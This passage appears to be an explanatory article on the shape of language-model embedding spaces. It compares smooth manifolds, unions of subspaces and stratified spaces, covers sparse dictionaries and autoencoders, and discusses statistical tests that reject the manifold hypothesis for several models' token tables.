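# Language-model embedding spaces as unions of subspaces or strata, and their recovery with sparse dictionaries

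## What is an embedding space, and what would its shape tell us?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. It first turns the text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and researchers call the space that holds a model's vectors its embedding space. Nearby points tend to represent text with related meanings. The vectors do not fill the space evenly, and the shape they form is an open question in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. The shape matters because the tools for finding or changing a concept inside a model work as intended only on data of a particular shape.

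### From a sentence to vectors

GPT-2 is a small open model from 2019. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. The tokens are words and word fragments, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them. Suppose it splits "The river bank flooded" into four tokens, one per word.

GPT-2 looks up each token in a table with one row of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the **token embedding**. It carries no context, so "bank" has the same row in "The savings bank closed" and "The river bank flooded". Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) study only this table in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They point out that its rows differ from the whole-sequence embeddings that many software interfaces return.

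Context enters next. The model adds a fixed vector for the token's position in the sentence, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains, and sends the sum through its layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

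$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The vector $h_i^l$ is the **hidden state**, or activation. Four tokens and 12 layers make 48 of them. Attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "bank" can absorb "river" but not "flooded", and it differs from the hidden state at "bank" after "savings".

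Search engines and similar applications need one vector for a whole text. In models that read from left to right, only the final token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. For this reason, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), most people use that hidden state as the **text vector**, usually taking it from the last layer. *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that this vector is biased towards predicting the next token rather than representing the text's meaning. One remedy is to wrap the text in a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, so that predicting the next token comes closer to summarising the text.

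Evidence about one of these objects is not evidence about the others. The token table is a set of 50,257 points, fixed after training. Each context produces its own hidden states, and the last of these come after twelve rounds of updates to the vectors from the table. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) analyses last-layer vectors for reviews, tweets and news articles, so its results do not establish the shape of the token table.

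### Directions, subspaces and dimension

The vector (3, 4) is an arrow in the plane, five units long. Dividing it by its length gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). The multiples of a direction form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. If the origin is at a corner of a room's floor, adding multiples of the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives every point in the plane of the floor, a two-dimensional subspace. The plane of a tabletop parallel to the floor is also flat, but it doesn't pass through the origin, so it is called an affine subspace.

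A curved set can have a lower local dimension than the smallest subspace that contains it. For example, a circle drawn on the floor has local dimension one, because one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. But the smallest subspace that contains the circle is the floor, which is two-dimensional.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard first method for examining a cloud of points. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) have a variance of 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), so the diagonal accounts for 90% of the total. Getting a dimension from these variances requires choosing a threshold. Li and Sarwate count the directions needed to reach 75% of the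 variance, which gives the four points dimension one, whereas a 95% threshold would give them dimension two.

PCA also gives two dimensions for evenly spaced points on a circle, with half the variance in each, and it would give the same result for a filled disc, because it measures the flat space that contains a shape. To see the curve, one has to plot the points. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted hidden states from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Days, ages, temperatures and colours each formed a smooth curved arrangement.

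### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts are directions grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". This kind of arithmetic works less consistently than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, an older table of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

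The **linear representation hypothesis** is the claim that models represent concepts as directions that add together and that a linear map can read out. Its current formulation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as being about royalty. In that paper, a representation is linear if every feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and if features present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the vector $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature strengths to the vector has to be linear.

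The linear representation hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions. A single circular concept refutes the strong version, that every feature is a direction, but almost nothing could refute the weak version, that some features are. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The choice of feature mattered in one of their cases, where Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that models games of Othello. They tried to recover the board with linear probes, which are linear maps that predict a feature from hidden states. Probes for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The board was linearly readable, but in terms that the experimenters had not tried first. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats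 the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations are counted as the same.

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need many more concepts than that. **Superposition** is the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with $n$. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but only slightly if few are active at once.

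Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

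*Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference between two neighbouring features in the pentagon when both are active at strength 1. Their directions are 72° apart and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so projecting onto the first feature's direction gives a reading of 1.31 instead of 1. If the other feature were two places round, at 144°, the reading would be 0.19.

A non-linear readout can filter much of this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single line, pointing in opposite directions, and each occurs independently with probability $p$. A decoder that assigns positive values to one feature and negative values to the other fails only when both occur and cancel out. At $p = 0.05$, it recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features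 are. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even when the next layer has to read them linearly. The number of features active at the same time is a tighter limit. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as the square of that number, while methods that search for a sparse solution need a width that grows in proportion to it, up to a logarithmic factor.

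### Working backwards with a dictionary

If each hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover that set from the hidden states. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of the prompt "Can you tell me about Java?", for which a good decomposition would show whether the model's vector represents the programming language or the island.

A **dictionary** is a learned set of vectors for building other vectors, and each member is an **atom**. Here is a dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions:

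$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,1,0),\quad d_3=(0,0,1),\quad d_4=(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac13).$$

The vector (2, 2, 2) equals $3d_4 + 1d_3$, because $3d_4$ is (2, 2, 1) and $d_3$ supplies the missing unit. Its **sparse code** is the list of coefficients (0, 0, 1, 3), with two entries that are not zero. The code (2, 2, 2, 0) also rebuilds the vector exactly but spends three atoms on it. Sparse coding favours the shorter description. In the form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give, it looks for the dictionary $D$ and the codes $z$ that minimise

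$$\sum_x \lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error over all the data. The penalty $R(z)$ rises as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

Searching for the best code separately for every vector is slow. A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** replaces the search with a small network that computes the code in one pass and then rebuilds the vector:

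$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the dictionary $D$. The function $g$ produces the zeros. In a ReLU SAE it replaces negative values with zero, and in a TopK SAE it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero.

Like SAEs, K-SVD learns a dictionary. The algorithm is some twenty years old and alternates between choosing atoms for each vector and improving the atoms. The Stanford AI Lab sped it up enough to process language-model embeddings in eight minutes, and the resulting dictionaries were competitive with SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark. The researchers suggest that both methods may be near the limit of what the problem allows. They may be right, but both methods assume that every vector is built from single directions, so their similar results cannot test that assumption.

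*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the same premise and writes the hypothesis as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $A$ holds the directions and the code $z$ is nonnegative with at most $K$ nonzero entries. If the codes range over enough combinations, any rival dictionary that efficiently trades its size against the length of its descriptions must need at least $2K$ atoms for some input. The true dictionary never needs more than $K$, so it would be distinguishable from such rivals if concepts really are single directions.

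### Why the shape matters

If the seven weekdays instead sit at equal steps around a circle, an SAE that can use only one atom per vector, with a positive coefficient, needs seven atoms to reconstruct them. Each atom looks like a separate concept and none represents the week, even though two directions span the plane containing the circle. A method that compares only angles makes the opposite error, merging two concepts that lie in the same direction from the origin but at different distances. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts two concepts in an SAE as merged when the active units give the same description of both.

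Hindupur and colleagues trace such failures to the design of the SAE. ReLU SAEs work for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK SAEs can work for concepts that differ by angle, but they use the same number of atoms for every input, so they fit badly when some concepts have more dimensions than others. In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed the concepts that did not meet these conditions.

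Measurement has the same weakness. Robinson and colleagues observe that algorithms for learning manifolds, such as the widely used UMAP, return a smooth surface even when the data did not come from one. The user gets no error message when this happens.

Steering, which adds a vector to hidden states to change what a model writes, depends on shape most directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) names the linear representation hypothesis as the basis for steering and argues that steering is reliable only to the extent that the hypothesis is true. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from any day. Bhalla and colleagues give this kind of departure from the curve as one reason steering with a single SAE feature so often fails.

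### The candidate shapes

The simplest candidate for the shape of an embedding space is a single smooth surface, or manifold. It may curve, but it has the same dimension everywhere, like the skin of a balloon.

Another is a union of subspaces, which are lines, planes and higher-dimensional flat spaces that all pass through the origin. Every vector lies on at least one of them. Sparse dictionaries generate data of this kind. If two of the four atoms above are active at a time, there are six possible pairs, and each pair spans its own plane.

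The last is a stratified space, which Li and Sarwate propose for their text vectors. It consists of smooth pieces, possibly of different dimensions, that fit together at their edges, as a flagpole (a line) meets a lawn (a surface).

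## How do a manifold, a union of subspaces and a stratified space differ?

A flagpole on a lawn is a stratified space. It is not a manifold, because the point where the pole meets the lawn looks like neither a line nor a surface. It is not a union of subspaces either, because lines and planes extend forever, while the pole and the lawn end. Stratified spaces are the broadest of the three classes, because every smooth manifold is a stratified space with a single stratum and every finite union of subspaces is also stratified. Many shapes therefore remain possible after a result rules out a manifold. Likewise, the claim that a model's vectors form a stratified space is not very informative without the dimensions of the strata and a description of how they meet.

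### Manifolds

A manifold of dimension $n$ is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that a continuous, reversible deformation turns into ordinary $n$-dimensional space. The surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional manifold because any small enough patch of it can be flattened into a piece of a plane. Li and Sarwate also require the space to be Hausdorff and second-countable, two technical conditions that every set of vectors in $\mathbb{R}^N$ meets.

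Two crossing lines form a manifold everywhere except at the crossing. Removing a point from a line leaves two pieces, but removing the crossing leaves four, so no deformation can turn the area around the crossing into a stretch of line. In *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference*, Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee (2010) use local homology to express this kind of count algebraically. For a curve, this means counting the arms that leave a point and subtracting one, which gives one at an ordinary point and three at the crossing.

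Deformation can also straighten the letter V, so the V is a manifold in this loose sense despite its corner. A smooth manifold must also have a tangent line or plane at every point, changing smoothly from one point to the next, and the V has none at its corner. In most work on embeddings, "manifold" means a smooth manifold. Bhalla and colleagues adopt this strict definition as a working assumption for their curved arrangements of days and colours, but admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

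### Unions of subspaces

Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, write a union of subspaces as

$$\mathcal{U} = \bigcup_i V_i,$$

where each $V_i$ is a subspace. A vector in $\mathcal{U}$ lies in one of the $V_i$, but nobody knows in advance which. If $V_1$ is the line through $v_1$ and $V_2$ is the line through $v_2$, the union contains $5v_1$ and $-2v_2$ but not $v_1 + v_2$. As *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) puts the general rule, the sum of two members of a union usually falls outside it. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, accordingly specify a union "(not the span)" of subspaces. The span is the smallest single subspace that contains them all. PCA estimates the span, so it cannot tell points spread evenly along three perpendicular axes from a solid ball.

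A union of subspaces is a meaningful description only if the number of subspaces is small, because any thousand vectors lie on a union of a thousand lines, one per vector. *A Dimension Reduction Scheme for the Computation of Optimal Unions of Subspaces* (2010) includes this limit in its definition of sparsity, calling a dataset $(l, k, \rho)$-sparse if $l$ subspaces, each of dimension at most $k$, fit it to within an error of $\rho$. A claim that real vectors lie near a union of subspaces needs to specify all three numbers.

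### Stratified spaces

Bendich and colleagues define a stratification of a $d$-dimensional space $X$ as a nested sequence of closed sets

$$X = X_d \supseteq X_{d-1} \supseteq \dots \supseteq X_0 \supseteq X_{-1} = \varnothing,$$

in which each difference $S_i = X_i \setminus X_{i-1}$ is either empty or a manifold of dimension $i$. The differences are the strata. For two crossing lines, $X_1$ is the whole cross and $X_0$ is the crossing point. That makes $S_0$ the crossing point and $S_1$ four half-lines without their endpoint.

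It follows that the boundary of a stratum lies in strata of lower dimension. Because $X_i$ is closed, any point that one can approach from inside $S_i$ belongs to $X_i$. If the point is not in $S_i$ itself, it must be in $X_{i-1}$. Writing $\overline{S_i}$ for $S_i$ together with all its limit points,

$$\overline{S_i} \setminus S_i \subseteq S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1}.$$

In a filled disc, for example, the interior is the two-dimensional stratum and its boundary, the rim, is the one-dimensional stratum.

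In a stratified space, the differences between successive nested sets must be manifolds. Li and Sarwate's definition for language-model embeddings instead requires the nested sets themselves to be manifolds. The largest of these sets is the whole space, so their definition, read literally, would make every stratified space a manifold, which is the structure they argue against. This is probably a slip of notation, since their boundary condition only makes sense for the differences. Their experiments do not depend on it.

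Mathematicians usually also require the pieces to fit together uniformly. One common rule, the frontier condition, says that if a piece meets the closure of another, it must lie wholly inside that closure. A plane pierced by a line breaks this rule if the whole line is one stratum and the rest of the plane is the other. Both strata are manifolds, but the closure of the plane's stratum contains only one point of the line. Making that point its own stratum fixes the problem and leaves two half-lines in dimension one. Bendich and colleagues note that this shape requires an adjustment to their basic definition, because they want every stratum to lie in the closure of the highest-dimensional one, and most of the line lies outside the plane.

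They also describe a stronger form of uniformity. Near any point of an $i$-dimensional stratum, the space should look like an $i$-dimensional ball multiplied by a cone over some smaller set, and that set should stay the same along the piece. (The cone over a set joins each point of the set to a single tip.) If three pages meet at the spine of a book, the neighbourhood of a point on the spine is a stretch of spine multiplied by a Y, which is the cone over three points.

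| Shape | Smooth manifold? | Finite union of subspaces? | Strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Yes, of dimension 2 | No | The whole surface (2) |
| Two lines crossing at the origin | No, because of the crossing | Yes | Crossing (0), four half-lines (1) |
| Plane pierced by a line at the origin | No, because of the piercing point | Yes | Piercing point (0), two half-lines (1), rest of the plane (2) |
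| Cone with one tip | No, because of the tip | No | Tip (0), rest of the surface (2) |
| A circle and a separate sphere | No, because the dimensions differ | No | Circle (1), sphere (2) |

The cone is a manifold in the loose sense, since you can press it flat, but it has no tangent plane at its tip. A double cone, shaped like an hourglass, is not a manifold even in the loose sense, because removing its tip splits it into two pieces, while removing a point from a plane leaves the plane in one piece.

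The circle and the sphere satisfy every boundary rule only because they never meet. Calling two separate clusters like these a stratified space adds nothing to saying that they have different dimensions. They also cannot be a union of subspaces, because all subspaces contain the origin and so would meet there.

### Belonging to one piece or adding several

In a union, each vector needs only one piece. In an **additive mixture**, each vector is a sum of points from several pieces at once. Bhalla and colleagues define it for smooth manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_m$ in the space of hidden states. In slightly simplified notation,

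$$x = \sum_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad x_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is a small selection of the $m$ manifolds and can change from one vector to the next. The set of all sums that take one point from each of several sets is their Minkowski sum. If every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a single ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

A line and a plane in three dimensions show how the union of two subspaces differs from their sum. Suppose the plane contains all vectors $(a, b, 0)$ and the line contains all vectors $(0, 0, c)$. The vector $(2, 1, 3)$ lies on neither, so it is outside their union, but it is in their sum because it equals $(2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 3)$. Every vector $(a, b, c)$ can be split this way, so the sum is the whole space, and each split is unique. The union has zero volume, so a point chosen uniformly at random from any box has probability zero of landing on it.

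The two cases differ in local dimension. It is one or two in the union, depending on the piece, and three in the sum, because dimensions add when the pieces point in independent directions.

Curved pieces behave similarly, but their sum may not contain them. Suppose a model placed weekdays on a circle of radius 1 in one plane, and months on another such circle in a plane at right angles to the first. Vectors carrying both a weekday and a month would form a torus, a two-dimensional surface, and every point of it would be at least 1 away from both circles. A researcher who sampled text with weekdays alone, months alone and both would find three separate pieces with dimensions one, one and two. The researcher might well report a stratified space and miss that the model was adding vectors from two circles.

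Eldar and Mishali combine unions with sums. In their model, each vector is a sum of points from $k$ subspaces, chosen from a list of $m$. Each choice of $k$ subspaces gives one larger subspace, and the possible vectors form the union of all $\binom{m}{k}$ of these. For the floor and the vertical axis, $m = 2$, so setting $k = 1$ gives their union and $k = 2$ gives their sum.

A vector's split into parts stops being unique once the pieces have more dimensions in total than the space. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition by this condition. For example, adding the line through (1, 1, 1) to the floor and the vertical axis brings the total to four dimensions in a three-dimensional space. The vector (1, 1, 1) is then both a point on the new line and the sum of (1, 1, 0) on the floor and (0, 0, 1) on the vertical axis.

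Bhalla and colleagues use the additive mixture as a model to reason with and do not claim that it describes real networks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Structuring Sparsity*, their work on image models, and also assume that each manifold lies in a low-dimensional subspace. This is stronger than assuming low local dimension, because a one-dimensional curve can span a subspace with hundreds of dimensions.

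### Sparse codes as a union of subspaces

A vector built from $k$ of $M$ atoms lies in the subspace that those $k$ atoms span. There are "$M$ choose $k$" ways to pick the atoms, so the possible vectors form a union of that many subspaces, as *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms* (2011) notes, or fewer if some coincide. The earlier dictionary, with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ along the axes and $d_4 = (\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, gives six distinct planes when two atoms are active. In coordinates $(x, y, z)$, the three pairs without $d_4$ span the planes $z = 0$, $y = 0$ and $x = 0$. Pairing $d_4$ with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ gives $y = 2z$, $x = 2z$ and $x = y$.

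Conversely, if data lie in $l$ subspaces of dimension at most $k$, pooling a basis for each subspace gives a dictionary of at most $lk$ atoms, and every data point is a linear combination of at most $k$ of them, according to *A Dimension Reduction Scheme for the Computation of Optimal Unions of Subspaces*.

But the pooled dictionary allows far more subspaces than the data contain. Five subspaces of dimension 10 give 50 atoms with 10 active at a time, which allows about 10 billion combinations, only five of which occur in the data. Eldar and Mishali exclude the rest with block sparsity, in which atoms switch on and off in fixed groups. Five blocks of 10 atoms, with one block active at a time, generate exactly the five subspaces. An ordinary dictionary of 10,000 atoms with 32 active allows more than $10^{92}$ combinations. "Union of subspaces" can therefore mean a few unrelated subspaces or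 a vast number of overlapping ones, and evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other.

A sparse dictionary also produces strata. For four atoms at right angles in four dimensions, with at most two active, let $X_j$ be the set of vectors that use at most $j$ atoms. Then $X_0$ is the zero vector, $X_1$ is four lines and $X_2$ is six planes. The strata are the origin, the eight half-lines left after removing $X_0$ from $X_1$, and the 24 open quadrants left after removing $X_1$ from $X_2$, four from each plane. Shrinking one coefficient to zero moves a vector from a quadrant to a half-line on its edge, and shrinking the other moves it to the origin. The boundary of each stratum thus consists of vectors with fewer active atoms, as the definition requires.

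Olikier, Gallivan and Absil (2023), in *First-order optimization on stratified sets*, prove the corresponding result for sparse vectors with no negative entries, the kind of code a ReLU SAE computes. They also show that an optimiser approaching a lower stratum can appear to have converged when the error could still be reduced. Suppose a method may use only one of two atoms and gradually reduces the coefficient of the first to zero. The slope of the error along that atom can approach zero even though switching to the second atom would still lower the error. The method can switch only at the origin, because at every earlier point it can move only along the first atom.

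The result for codes carries over to the vectors themselves if each vector has only one code with $k$ active atoms. This holds if every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Suppose two such codes rebuild the same vector. Their difference rebuilds zero and, as *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) points out, has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Because the atoms it uses are independent, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

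The four atoms in three dimensions fail this condition, because no four vectors in three dimensions are independent. For example, (1, 1, 0) equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $\tfrac32 d_4 - \tfrac12 d_3$. The planes spanned by these two pairs of atoms cross along a line that contains no atom. The six planes still form a stratified space, but its one-dimensional stratum comes from seven lines, four for the atoms and three for crossings like this one. The number of active atoms therefore no longer identifies the stratum.

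Sparse coding and stratification are therefore compatible. If some texts activate three atoms and others activate thirty, a single dictionary gives pieces of dimension three and thirty, so variation in local dimension is not, on its own, evidence against a single sparse dictionary.

### What finite samples cannot decide

All these definitions describe continuous sets, but a researcher has a finite list of points. Any such list is a zero-dimensional manifold, and one can always draw a smooth curve through its points. A sample can therefore be evidence against a smooth manifold only if the hypothesis limits how sharply the manifold may bend. For example, the smooth curve $y = \sqrt{x^2 + \varepsilon^2}$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the corner $y = |x|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and measurement noise of 0.05, the two would look the same.

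Crossings have smooth imitations too. Mäder and Waas (2022), in *From Samples to Persistent Stratified Homotopy Types*, consider the curves

$$x_1^4 - x_1^2 + x_2^2 = s.$$

At $s = 0$ the curve is a figure of eight that crosses itself at the origin. At any other value of $s$ close to zero, the curve does not cross itself. It is one smooth loop with a narrow waist if $s$ is positive, and two separate loops if $s$ is negative. At $s = 0.0001$ the two sides of the waist are only 0.02 apart.

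With enough points, zooming in would distinguish a tight bend from a crossing. As magnification increases, a smooth curve looks more like a straight line, while the centre of the figure of eight looks more like two crossing lines. Mäder and Waas prove that this method can recover the singular points, where the shape is not a smooth manifold, for a broad class of spaces with two strata. The sample's error must shrink faster than the region being inspected. In their illustrations, a magnification of 3 wrongly marked the tight bends of the figure of eight as singular. A magnification of 6 corrected this when the sample was good enough. Zooming in further narrowed the marked area around the true crossing, but with a poorer sample it also marked points far from the crossing.

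Noise limits how small a ball we can use to examine local shape. A line blurred by 0.01 in every direction looks like a line in a ball of radius 0.5 and like a solid blob in a ball of radius 0.005. Bendich and colleagues therefore make the radius part of the definition, so that two points count as locally alike *at radius $r$*. A point near a crossing may be grouped with the crossing at one radius and with the ordinary points of the line at a smaller one. Any report of strata in real data should therefore include the range of radii at which they appear.

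Within these limits, detection can work well. *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (2019) uses the topology of small regions to find where pieces of different dimension meet, even if no data point lies exactly on the join. For example, the neighbours at a fixed distance from a point form two clumps if the point is on a line, a ring if it is on a surface, and four clumps if it is where two lines cross. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) scores how far each neighbourhood departs from flat space, and the score identifies the pinch point of a pinched surface. *HADES* (2023) reports a test that effectively distinguished manifolds from stratified spaces on artificial point clouds and handled noise and curvature. Unlike embeddings, these clouds had a known structure to check the results against.

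*Exploring Singularities in point clouds with the graph Laplacian* (2023) develops a test whose null hypothesis is that the data form a flat manifold near a given point. A rejection could be due to a crossing or only to curvature, and the test result does not show which. Tests on real embeddings have the same ambiguity.

Different PCA dimensions show that clusters have different shapes, but not that they are different strata. For example, one Gaussian cloud in three dimensions might have variances 1, 1 and 1 along the axes, and another 10, 1 and 1. At the 75% threshold that Li and Sarwate use, PCA gives the round cloud dimension three and the elongated one dimension one, since its longest axis accounts for 83% of the variance. Yet both clouds extend in every direction, and together they fill three-dimensional space, which is a single manifold. To establish strata, one would also have to show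 that the elongated cloud gets thinner as the noise falls, and that the pieces satisfy the boundary rules wherever they meet.

More data helps, but the amount needed rises steeply with dimension. Halving the spacing between points on a ten-dimensional piece takes about a thousand times as many points ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A researcher can collect more hidden states or vectors of whole texts by running more text through the model, but GPT-2's token table has a fixed set of rows, so it can't be sampled more densely.

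## Do embeddings lie on one smooth manifold?

The main evidence against a single smooth manifold concerns token embedding tables. A statistical test by Robinson and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) rejected the manifold hypothesis for all four open models they examined. The rejection is probably right, but it may rest on far fewer tokens than the published counts, and it does not establish what shape the tables have instead. The question is more open for hidden states, because most measurements give one average dimension per layer, which can be computed whether or not the data form a manifold.

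### Counting neighbours

The test grew out of earlier work by Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*. They estimated the local dimension at a token by counting its neighbours. In flat space of dimension $d$, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If tokens are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, the number $N(r)$ of tokens within distance $r$ of a given token grows in the same way:

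$$N(r) \approx C r^d, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log C + d \log r.$$

Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius therefore gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Sorting the distances from the token to all the others gives every point of the plot, because the $k$-th smallest distance is the radius at which the count reaches $k$.

Suppose 8 tokens lie within distance 1 of some token and 64 lie within distance 2. The slope between these radii is

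$$\frac{\log 64 - \log 8}{\log 2 - \log 1} = \frac{\log 8}{\log 2} = 3,$$

so the tokens nearby look three-dimensional. If 128 tokens lie within distance 4, doubling the radius again only doubles the count, and the slope falls to 1.

Balls with the smallest radii contain too few tokens to estimate the slope reliably, while large balls include distant regions and are affected by curvature. The 2024 study therefore fitted the slope over a middle range of radii, chosen for each model by inspecting the curves. The method's median estimates were close to the true dimension for simple shapes, at 0.98 for a circle, which has dimension one, and 1.97 for a sphere and 1.91 for a flat disc, which both have dimension two. These tests do not show how accurate the method is when the dimension is in the hundreds. The study also reported strongly negative curvature in every token table, but the evidence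 for this is weaker. For the flat disc, whose curvature is zero, the middle half of the curvature estimates ranged from −65 to 117.

The count measures volume only if the tokens are spread evenly. For example, a straight line might have ten points per unit of length, except for 100 points between 1 and 2 units to the right of the chosen point. There are then 20 points within distance 1 and 130 within distance 2. The log-log slope between these distances is 2.7 although the line has dimension one, so a sudden change in density can look like a change in dimension.

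### What a change of slope rules out

To turn the method into a test, Robinson and colleagues had to specify how sharply a manifold may bend. They used its **reach**, the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Tight bends and near-contact between two parts of the manifold both reduce the reach. At distances well below the reach, a manifold is nearly flat, so the slope should stay constant.

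Real data might have one dimension at short distances and another at long ones, like a long ribbon one centimetre wide. Around a point on the ribbon's centre line, a ball with a radius under half a centimetre cuts out a disc, so the slope is 2. A larger ball extends past both edges and gains area only along the length, so the slope falls towards 1. Robinson and colleagues describe such shapes as **fiber bundles**. A smooth map $p: T \to S$ sends the whole space $T$ onto a lower-dimensional base $S$, and its matrix of derivatives has rank $\dim S$ everywhere. Strictly, this defines a fibered manifold, but they shorten the name. For the ribbon, the base is the centre line, and the fiber over each point is the short segment across the ribbon. The fibers might be noise and the base the signal, as long as the noise has the same dimension everywhere.

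Their first theorem states that in a fiber bundle, within the reach, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. This gives two rules:

- A significant change of slope in either direction rejects a manifold of the assumed reach.
- A significant increase also rejects a fiber bundle of that reach.

In the example above, the slope fell from 3 to 1, which would count against a manifold but not against a fiber bundle. A token with 8, 16 and 128 neighbours within distances 1, 2 and 4 has a slope that rises from 1 to 3, which would count against both. The slope also rises at a point halfway up the flagpole, because a small ball around it contains only pole and a larger one includes some of the lawn.

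Robinson and colleagues illustrate the curves with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" has a steady slope of about 53. The slope for "¢" changes at a radius of about 3.9, and the slope for "$" changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0. None of these changes is significant at their threshold of 0.001, and all of them fall within a 5% range of distances, which suggests how fine the measurements are.

### Four token tables

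Besides GPT-2, they tested Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, and two general models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the other models' vectors have 4,096.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fiber bundle (small / large radius) | Small-radius dimension: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Large-radius dimension: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
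|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 12 / 7 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 0 / 1 | 4096, 4096, 4096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 1 / 2 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 / 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The test rejects about 0.1% of the tokens in each vocabulary. Even that small a share could rule out a manifold, since a manifold has to look flat near every point and one exception is enough. The more serious concern is that the rejections may be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.001, the test would reject about 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 even if all of them were regular, and about 32 in a vocabulary of 32,016.

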